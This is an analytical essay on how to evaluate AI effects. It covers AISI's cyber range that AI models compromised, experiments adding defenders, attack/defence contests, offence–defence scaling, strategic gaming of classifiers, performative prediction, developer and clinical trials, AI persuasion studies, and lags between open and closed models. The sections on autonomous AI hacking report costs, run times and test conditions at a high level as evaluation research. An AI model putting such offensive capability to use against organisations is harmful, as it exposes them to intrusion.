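Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* was the fastest run, which cost about $50. A security team that needs several hours to react might stop a 15-hour attack but not a five-hour one. The cost matters less, because a defender who made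 the attack ten times as expensive would raise the median cost to only $1,680, which would hardly discourage a rival company after valuable research.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for "a lot longer". The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, when a range that takes five months to build is first used, models can complete tasks about twice as long as they could when work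 on it began.

#### Reasons for caution about the result

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what the public could get the released versions to do. Zero Energy's machines ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI also disabled one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked poorly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

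Because the network was misconfigured, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. AISI says they in effect began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who has already got inside. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do after entry, but not much evidence of whether they could get in. For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test starting positions both inside and outside it.

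Some conditions made the attack harder than it might be elsewhere. The models had no internet access or human help. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated network also lacked the outdated equipment that many real companies keep, and had no real users to make mistakes. But it was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for at least part of their security.

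Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded the same day in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC had helped review the range's security design. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he wrote that the result neither proves that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor provides evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

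These statements are consistent, because a model may be able to break into many ordinary companies and still fail against a bank with a good security team. Zero Energy makes the claim about ordinary companies more believable but doesn't test the claim about the bank.

### Experiments that add a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a paper from April 2026, researchers added a defender to simulated networks. On one network, the attacker captured 6 of 6 targets without a defender and none against the strongest defences. On another, captures fell from 20 of 30 to none.

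These are large effects, but the experiment was small. If the six captures were independent attempts, a defence that let through as many as 39% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of stopping all six. With 30 attempts, that 39% would fall to just under 10%. Cutting off one server can protect several targets at once, so captures on the same network are unlikely to be independent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

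The defender also had a head start and knowledge of its network. Many real defenders have both, because a company usually owns its network for years before anyone attacks it. But preparing before an attack improves the fixed defence, and testing that preparation doesn't measure how well the defender reacts once an attack begins. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare a defender who can act only before the attack with one who can act only after it starts.

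In the larger of the two networks, the strongest defence had made every server unreachable. This prevented the attacker from capturing anything, but it also prevented the company's staff and customers from using the servers. If the attacker's aim was to disrupt the business, the defence itself had achieved that aim. The zero for this network is evidence that a defender can stop an attack by making the service unavailable, which few security engineers would have doubted, but not that a defender could stop it while the company carried on working.

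The paper's researchers have a commercial interest in the field. That is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the experiment with a requirement that the servers stay up, though it doesn't make the original counts wrong.

#### Contests in which both sides attack and defend

An earlier experiment had scored AI agents directly on this requirement. Security students and professionals hold contests in which each team receives the same faulty programs and must repair its own copy while breaking into the other team's. In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) entered agents in 23 of these contests, some attacking and others defending.

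| Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender repairs a fault | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a fault and keeps the service available | 23.9% |
| Defender stops every intrusion | 15.2% |

On the simplest measure, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers. When defenders had to keep the service running, their success rate fell by more than half, and the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The difference was also not significant when defenders had to stop every intrusion.

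Both figures describe the same work by the agents, but a reader who saw only the 54.3% would conclude that AI favours defenders, while one who saw only the 15.2% might conclude the opposite. Which figure to use depends on the claim. A company that can close its website for an afternoon may accept a repair that takes the site offline, but a hospital needs its patient records to stay available.

The gap between 28.3% and 15.2% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the sides were equal. The percentages fit counts out of 46, which would be two teams in each of the 23 contests. With so few results, the gap is compatible with anything from a small lead for defenders to a lead of about 30 percentage points for attackers.

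The rates also measure success at different tasks. A defender can repair a fault that the other team never tried to use, and an attacker can fail because it is unskilled, even if the defender does nothing. Harder repairs would lower the defenders' rate without making the attackers better. To measure the effect of the defence, researchers would have to compare how often the same attacker gets in with and without the defender running.

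Most serious attacks also continue after initial access. In a company network, the attacker then has to find and reach its target, which gives the defenders more chances to notice the intrusion. A contest between two machines leaves out most of this later stage, which makes up most of the AISI ranges.

In a June 2026 study of 20 runs, the outcomes split by network. If, for example, an attacker wins all ten runs on one network and loses all ten on another, its average success rate of 50% describes neither network, and another hundred runs on the same two would not help much in predicting the result on a third. An evaluator with money for 20 runs will usually learn more from two runs on each of ten networks than from ten runs on each of two.

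### Designing a test with a defender

The score should account for the disruption and expense the defence causes. Testers can measure lost service by having simulated staff send messages, open files and place orders throughout the run. Repairs and extra equipment cost money, as does the time people spend investigating alarms.

False alarms are easy to overlook because most experiments include an attack in every run. Suppose that shutting down a shop's website for a day costs £20,000, that a successful break-in costs £200,000 and that a shutdown always prevents one. Shutting down at every alarm is worthwhile if at least one alarm in ten is real. If only one in 50 is real, the shop spends £1 million on shutdowns to prevent one £200,000 loss. A defender that shuts down at every alarm would still have a perfect record in tests where every alarm is real. Some runs should therefore contain only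 ordinary activity, and the defender should not know which they are.

**Testers could vary the defender's skill and head start.** Results against one kind of defender may not hold for others. Testers could use an inexperienced defender and an expert, giving each a head start of nothing, a day or a month. At 20 runs each, these six conditions would need 120 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the attacker's side would cost about $20,000, which is modest for a government institute. Time is a greater obstacle, since 120 runs of 15.4 hours would take 77 days if testers can run only one at a time. Skilled human defenders would also be expensive to hire for that long, so most such tests will probably use AI defenders, with people in a small sample of runs.

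These tests could show that an AI attacker's advantage depends on surprise. If it succeeds nine times in ten against defenders with no warning but only once in ten against defenders with a day's notice, its owner may gain a lot from a first attack and little from later ones.

Testers should let the attacker adapt as well, because a defence that reduces captures to zero may have stopped only the attack it was tested against, as happened with KataGo's repairs. The attacker should search again with full knowledge of the defence, and the defender should then be allowed to respond. If captures stay near zero over several rounds, the defence is much more impressive than one that has faced an unprepared attacker once.

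**Reporting undefended and defended results together shows how much the defender contributed.** If two models each reach their goal in 90% of undefended runs, an undefended test would rank them equal, even if one succeeds in 60% of defended runs and the other in 10%. The undefended result is still worth publishing because it allows comparison with earlier models, and because some organisations have nobody watching for attacks. In May 2026 AISI said it planned to add active defences to its ranges. Zero Energy had automated protection but no responding team, so a version with a team would show how much the December result depended on not having one.

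### Organisations that adopt defences slowly

A defended range shows what a defence can do for organisations that have it, but many don't, often because of money or neglect rather than a lack of known methods. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised keeping systems off the internet unless they need it, repairing faults within hours instead of days, watching continuously for intruders and keeping tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits long-standing weaknesses.

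Existing defences don't protect everyone, and an attacking system's average success rate across all organisations can hide this. Suppose the system succeeds 90% of the time against organisations with no security team and 10% of the time against those with one, and that 30% of organisations have a team. Attackers who choose targets at random succeed 66% of the time, but a criminal who only wants money can choose unprotected targets and succeed 90% of the time. If the share of organisations with a team rises to 60%, the success rate of random attacks falls to 42%. The criminal's rate stays at 90%, as long as he can tell who is protected and enough unprotected targets remain.

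A spy who wants one company's research cannot switch to a weaker target. If that company has a good team, the spy's chance of success is 10%, however careless other firms are. The same system may therefore give criminals a large advantage over small businesses but give a state almost none over a well-defended laboratory. These are separate claims under the form set out earlier, because the "over whom" is different.

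A laboratory result is also less reassuring when the defence it tested takes a long time to spread. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A firm that will replace its old servers in 2029 gains nothing from a test showing that new servers would have withstood attacks in 2026. An evaluator relying on a defence should find out what share of the relevant organisations use it now, and how quickly they adopted the last similar one.

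Slow organisations can still improve, even without developing their own expertise. Cloud providers can update thousands of customers' systems at once, and an insurer can refuse to cover a firm that leaves known faults unrepaired. Neither measure will help with equipment that its owner cannot scan or update, which Haigh advised organisations to take offline.

### What happens as both sides invest more

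AI can also help defenders find faults in their own software, so the offence–defence balance will depend on what happens when both sides acquire better tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, equal increases in investment help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

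A simplified version of their argument about software runs as follows. Suppose a program has ten faults, and the attacker and the defender each find any given fault with probability *p*, independently of one another. The defender repairs every fault it finds before the attack. The attacker needs one fault that it has found and the defender has missed, so each fault is usable with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and

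chance of a successful attack = 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]¹⁰.

When both sides search very little, the attacker usually finds no faults. When both search more, the attacker finds several, and the defender is unlikely to have fixed them all. When both search almost exhaustively, the attacker finds nearly every fault, but so does the defender, and little is left to exploit.

The model can be extended to an organisation that installs repairs slowly. If each repair has only a 50% chance of being in place when the attack comes, the usable share of faults is *p*(1 − *p*/2).

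| Chance that each side finds a given fault | Attack succeeds if all repairs are in place | Attack succeeds if half are in place |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, the organisation that acts promptly is in more danger at first but eventually becomes safer than it was at the start. The slow organisation faces the same early danger but doesn't become safer later, because the attacker's search keeps improving while half of the defender's discoveries go unused. Whether an advance in AI favours attack or defence can therefore depend on how promptly an organisation acts on what its defenders find.

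The defender's later advantage depends on faults running out. If programmers add new code faster than defenders can check it, the number of faults may stay high no matter how good the search becomes. The model also assumes that both sides search equally well. A defender with the source code and early access to a new AI model could do better than the table suggests, while one who cannot afford the AI model would do worse. A repair is useful only if the program still works afterwards, and many defenders in the 2025 contests failed at this.

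Garfinkel and Dafoe don't establish how much investment it takes before further investment starts to favour the defender, and researchers can't find that point by testing at a single budget. They could look for it on a cyber range by giving both sides the same budget, doubling it several times and recording the attacker's success rate at each level. If the rate rises and then falls, they have found the turning point for that network. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the turning point may lie at a higher budget or not exist. They should run the series twice, once with repairs installed within hours and once with a delay typical of the organisations they want to protect.

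## Measuring how users and the people being judged change their behaviour

Tests that pit attackers against defenders reveal little about how users and the people a system judges will respond to it, because these groups seldom want to defeat it. Evaluators have to measure their responses in other ways.

### A pass mark that people can see

Suppose a college admits applicants who score 70 or more on a test, because past students with such scores did well. Admission is worth 10 units to each applicant, and coaching costs 1 unit for each point it adds to the score, without making anyone a better student. An applicant who would score 64 without coaching will pay 6 units to reach 70, but one who would score 58 won't pay 12. Everyone who starts at 60 or more therefore reaches 70, assuming that applicants at exactly 60, who only break even, also pay for coaching.

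A college that expects this can raise the mark to 80. Applicants who started on 70 or more will then pay to reach 80 if they need to, and those who started lower will give up. The table shows the results for 40 applicants, one at each whole score from 50 to 89.

| Pass mark | Do applicants respond? | Admitted | Admitted from below 70 | Paid by qualified applicants | Paid by the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
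| 70 | No | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Yes | 30 | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| 80 | Yes | 20 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| 80 | No | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the pass mark restores the college's original selection, but qualified applicants now pay for coaching. If the college raises the mark and nobody gets coaching, it turns away half the applicants it wanted.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the general problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his details from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

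*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is 1 if the rule accepts him and −1 if it rejects him. Acceptance is thus worth 2, and he will change only if that costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original details. In the paper's own example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and parents respond by filling their attics with books nobody reads.

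Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including the cost of buying books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. Their method did better than a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged the costs. But they modelled the spammers' responses, so the experiment does not show what real spammers would have done.

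The cost of raising a score also differs between people. If coaching costs a poor applicant 2 units a point, she will not pay 16 units to get from 72 to 80, while a richer applicant whose coaching costs half a unit a point will pay 9 units to get from 62 to 80. No single pass mark can then select the same people as before.

The college can check the scores for signs that applicants responded to the rule. With the mark at 70, coaching would leave nobody between 60 and 69 and eleven applicants on exactly 70. Some applicants may have learned something from the coaching, so this pattern would not prove that it was useless. To find out, the college could check whether students who scored just above the mark do as well in their courses as students with the same scores did before it announced the rule.

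### When a model changes the data it learns from

Many organisations deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when this works. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case where the data change because people are trying to get a better decision.

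Suppose that 5% of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point of defaults:

default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate.

The first model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, the bank prices its loans accordingly, and 7.5% default. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. Each point of predicted risk adds half a point of defaults, so with repeated retraining the predictions settle at 10%. If each point added 1.2 points instead, successive predictions would be 5%, 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and would keep climbing.

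Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

- **ε (sensitivity)** is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The paper measures the shift by the least work needed to turn one distribution of data into the other, as if moving a pile of earth.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how fast the slope of the loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, can change when the model or the data change.
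- **γ (strong convexity)** is the least curvature of the loss. A higher γ means that the penalty rises more steeply as the model moves away from its best setting.

When the condition holds, each retraining cuts the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If the bank's loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so an ε of 0.5 meets the condition but 1.2 does not. With an ε of 0.5, the distance halves each time, from 5 points to 2.5 to 1.25.

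Retraining may still settle when the condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the predictions alternate for ever. A traffic app could behave like this if drivers avoided a road whenever it forecast a jam and all returned whenever it forecast a clear road. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a weaker condition guarantees settling when the model influences only part of the data. If a quarter of the bank's data did not respond to the model, the factor of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and the predictions would settle.

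A stable model can still do harm. The bank's final model correctly predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, but the interest rates the bank charges cause half of those defaults. An evaluator who checked only predictive accuracy would see the model improve with every retraining.

To estimate ε, the bank could use slightly different models in randomly chosen branches and compare the defaults that follow. It would have to repeat the experiment from time to time, because the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same response. Borrowers who learn, or who change their expectations as the firms in Lucas's tax example did, would violate that assumption.

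### Programmers who would not work without AI

Users also change their behaviour, which can make a tool's effect harder to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run two trials with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

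METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The table compares the results, with the confidence intervals given by METR (2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

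METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

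Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each but does not help with the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If he withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will compare 70 hours with 62 and find a saving of only 11%.

METR therefore thinks its later estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase. The developers' reluctance isn't conclusive either, since developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Time records had also become less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

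Even without these problems, the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter would not show how much the developers had learned, because the tools had improved in the meantime and only ten of the original sixteen developers came back. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from that of better tools by giving the same new tool to experienced AI users and to programmers who had never used AI tools.

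### Doctors with the tool switched off

A tool can also change how well people work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that may turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

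This was an observational study, so doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that other trends over time or the season could also explain the fall, as the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

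In one of several published replies to the study, a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to parts of the job the AI did not do for them, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They did not think this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals keep up the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Replying to this letter and others, the Polish team said that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test.

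The team also pointed out that trials comparing AI with no AI can overstate the tool's benefit if doctors have become worse at working without it. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before a clinic buys the tool, then in 30% when it is on and 22% when it is off. A trial that compares days with and without the tool will show a gain of 8 points, but detection is only 2 points higher than before the clinic bought it.

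A later Norwegian trial looked for the same loss of skill and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

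| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool. Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The results of the two studies, both co-authored by Yuichi Mori, seem to conflict but may both be right.

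The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Audiences

People might learn to distrust a persuasive AI system or grow tired of it. The best recent experiments measure AI's persuasiveness on people who have had little chance to do either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford University first released in June. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed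 it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again.

AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

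To let the human persuaders adapt, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 50 words a message and a minute and a half per reply. Under these limits the AI made 12 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 37 normally. A messaging platform that imposed similar limits might therefore remove the AI's advantage over expert humans, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debater.

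In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Changes of opinion can fade because people forget or hear other arguments, so this decline is not evidence that participants had learned to resist persuasion.

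**There is little evidence on resistance to AI persuasion.** Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but seeing a label on a message is different from knowing throughout a 14-minute conversation that the other party is a machine. Many participants took part more than once, but the researchers leave to future work whether repeated conversations strengthen or weaken the effect. Participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, which suggests that resistance will not come easily.

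The researchers also paid people to take part in the experiments, and reaching people who have not agreed to listen may be harder, as it was for the makers of election deepfakes. Each participant talked to one persuader at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens when rival campaigns both use AI on the same voters.

To measure resistance, researchers could randomly assign people to have either five conversations with a persuasive AI or five neutral ones, then have everyone discuss a new issue with the persuasive AI. If that discussion shifted opinions by 8 points in the first group and 13 in the second, earlier exposure would have reduced the effect by 5 points. Telling a random half of each group that their partner was an AI would show whether disclosure mattered, and whether it mattered more to people with earlier exposure.

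### Designs that capture the change

Each of the main designs for measuring such changes has a different weakness.

| Design | What it can capture | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trial | Learning, boredom and carelessness | Months of pay and record-keeping, and people who drop out | Changes slower than the trial, and the effects of newer tools |
| Period with the tool withdrawn | Gain or loss of unaided skill | Loss of the tool's benefits, and refusals to take part | Other changes over the same period, if there is no comparison group |
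| Whole groups randomised together | Habits that spread among colleagues or neighbours | Many more participants | Habits that spread from one group to another |
| Measurement after people know how the system works | Gaming, distrust and informed use | Disclosure of the rules, with possible harm to real decisions | Responses that need more time or higher stakes |

Long trials of AI tools are difficult because the tools change quickly. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 on one version of its software, which made the phases comparable, but by the end hospitals could buy newer products. If researchers allow updates during a trial, they cannot easily tell whether the users or the tool improved. One compromise is to update the tool for most users but keep a small group on the original version.

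Randomising whole groups matters when people influence one another. If half the clerks in an office get a new program, they may teach its tricks to the other half, and the difference between them will shrink even if the program works well. Assigning entire offices avoids this, much as the Rajasthan trial assigned whole police stations. The price is a less precise result, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. Statisticians divide the number of participants by

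1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. With 20 offices of 50 clerks and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 clerks provide about as much information as 290 unrelated people. Doubling the number of clerks in each office raises this only to about 336, while doubling the number of offices raises it to 580.

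A trial can combine several of these designs by introducing the tool in different offices or clinics at randomly chosen dates. If the Polish clinics had done this over a year, researchers could have compared doctors who had the AI with doctors still waiting for it in the same month, and the season would have affected both groups. This design takes more coordination, and no comparison group remains once every clinic has the tool.

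METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to give up AI, though a few days without it may not reveal lasting changes in skill. An organisation about to introduce a tool can avoid part of the problem by recording how well its staff work before the tool arrives. The Polish researchers could make their comparison only because the clinics already had such records.

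## Measuring how fast competitors catch up

In the first section, one of two freight firms used a planning system to cut its cost per parcel from £10 to £7, and its rival bought the same system a year later. Suppose each firm handles a million parcels a year and charges £11. While only the first firm has the system, it earns an extra £3 million a year at the same price. Once both firms have it, they compete for customers by charging less, until the price falls to about £8. Customers then get the whole saving, and both firms again earn about £1 a parcel. The second firm still had to buy the system, because it could not have survived with costs of £10 and a price of £8.

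The first firm's gain depends on how long it had the system to itself. A year was worth £3 million, but three months would have been worth £750,000, less than the £1 million the system cost to develop.

This period is the catch-up lag, which was just over four years for the atomic bomb. For a level of capability *c*,

lag(*c*) = date the competitor first reaches *c* − date the leader first reached *c*.

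A competitor can be three months behind the leader at one capability level and three years behind at another. If no competitor has reached a level yet, the time since the leader reached it is only a minimum for the lag. An average of completed lags leaves out these cases, so it can be misleadingly short just after the leader has jumped ahead.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

The best-measured lag in AI is between closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, any competitor with enough computing power can have it too.

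Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, a rule that favours the open model. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

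An earlier comparison by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. Both averages may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and developers of closed models sometimes don't release their best model.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two open models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and also ran them on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind on the networks. DeepSeek did worse on the main network than Claude Sonnet 4.5,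 which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI's headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag there. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, so we can see how much the lag depends on the test. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, which published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of many tests, but scored nine points below the best closed model at the time.

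| Comparison | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

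CAISI's detailed scores suggest why the estimates differ. On a public set of school-competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. On a non-public test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai could not have prepared for the non-public test, but that may not be the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems were too easy to separate the two models and a public benchmark of exploit writing also shows a wide gap, 21.4% to 40.7%.

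Nearly all the newer estimates put the lag between three and seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These analysts used different tests and different rules for matching models, so their figures do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

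### Turning a lag into a gap

A lag measures how late a competitor is, and a gap measures how much worse it is today. If the leader improves at a steady rate,

gap = rate of improvement × lag.

The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to about 5 points. But the average gap Epoch measured between January and May 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Most of the difference probably comes from the generous rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, or 7.5 points. Anyone who converts a published lag into a gap in points should therefore check how the researchers defined catching up.

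The same lag produces a larger gap if progress speeds up. At 30 points a year, a competitor four months behind would be 10 points behind. For capabilities that double at regular intervals, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time).

The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that, like AISI's, measured hacking ability by the length of tasks models could complete. Open models were about 5.7 months behind. Task length doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. With the same lag, the leader could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower's at the slower rate and twice as long at the faster rate.

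Whether the larger gap matters depends on the contest. If two sides face each other today, the weaker one is worse off when the gap doubles. If the concern is that criminals will eventually gain a particular capability, a four-month lag gives defenders four months to prepare, however fast the leader is moving. When the leader moves faster, though, defenders may have more capabilities to prepare for in those four months.

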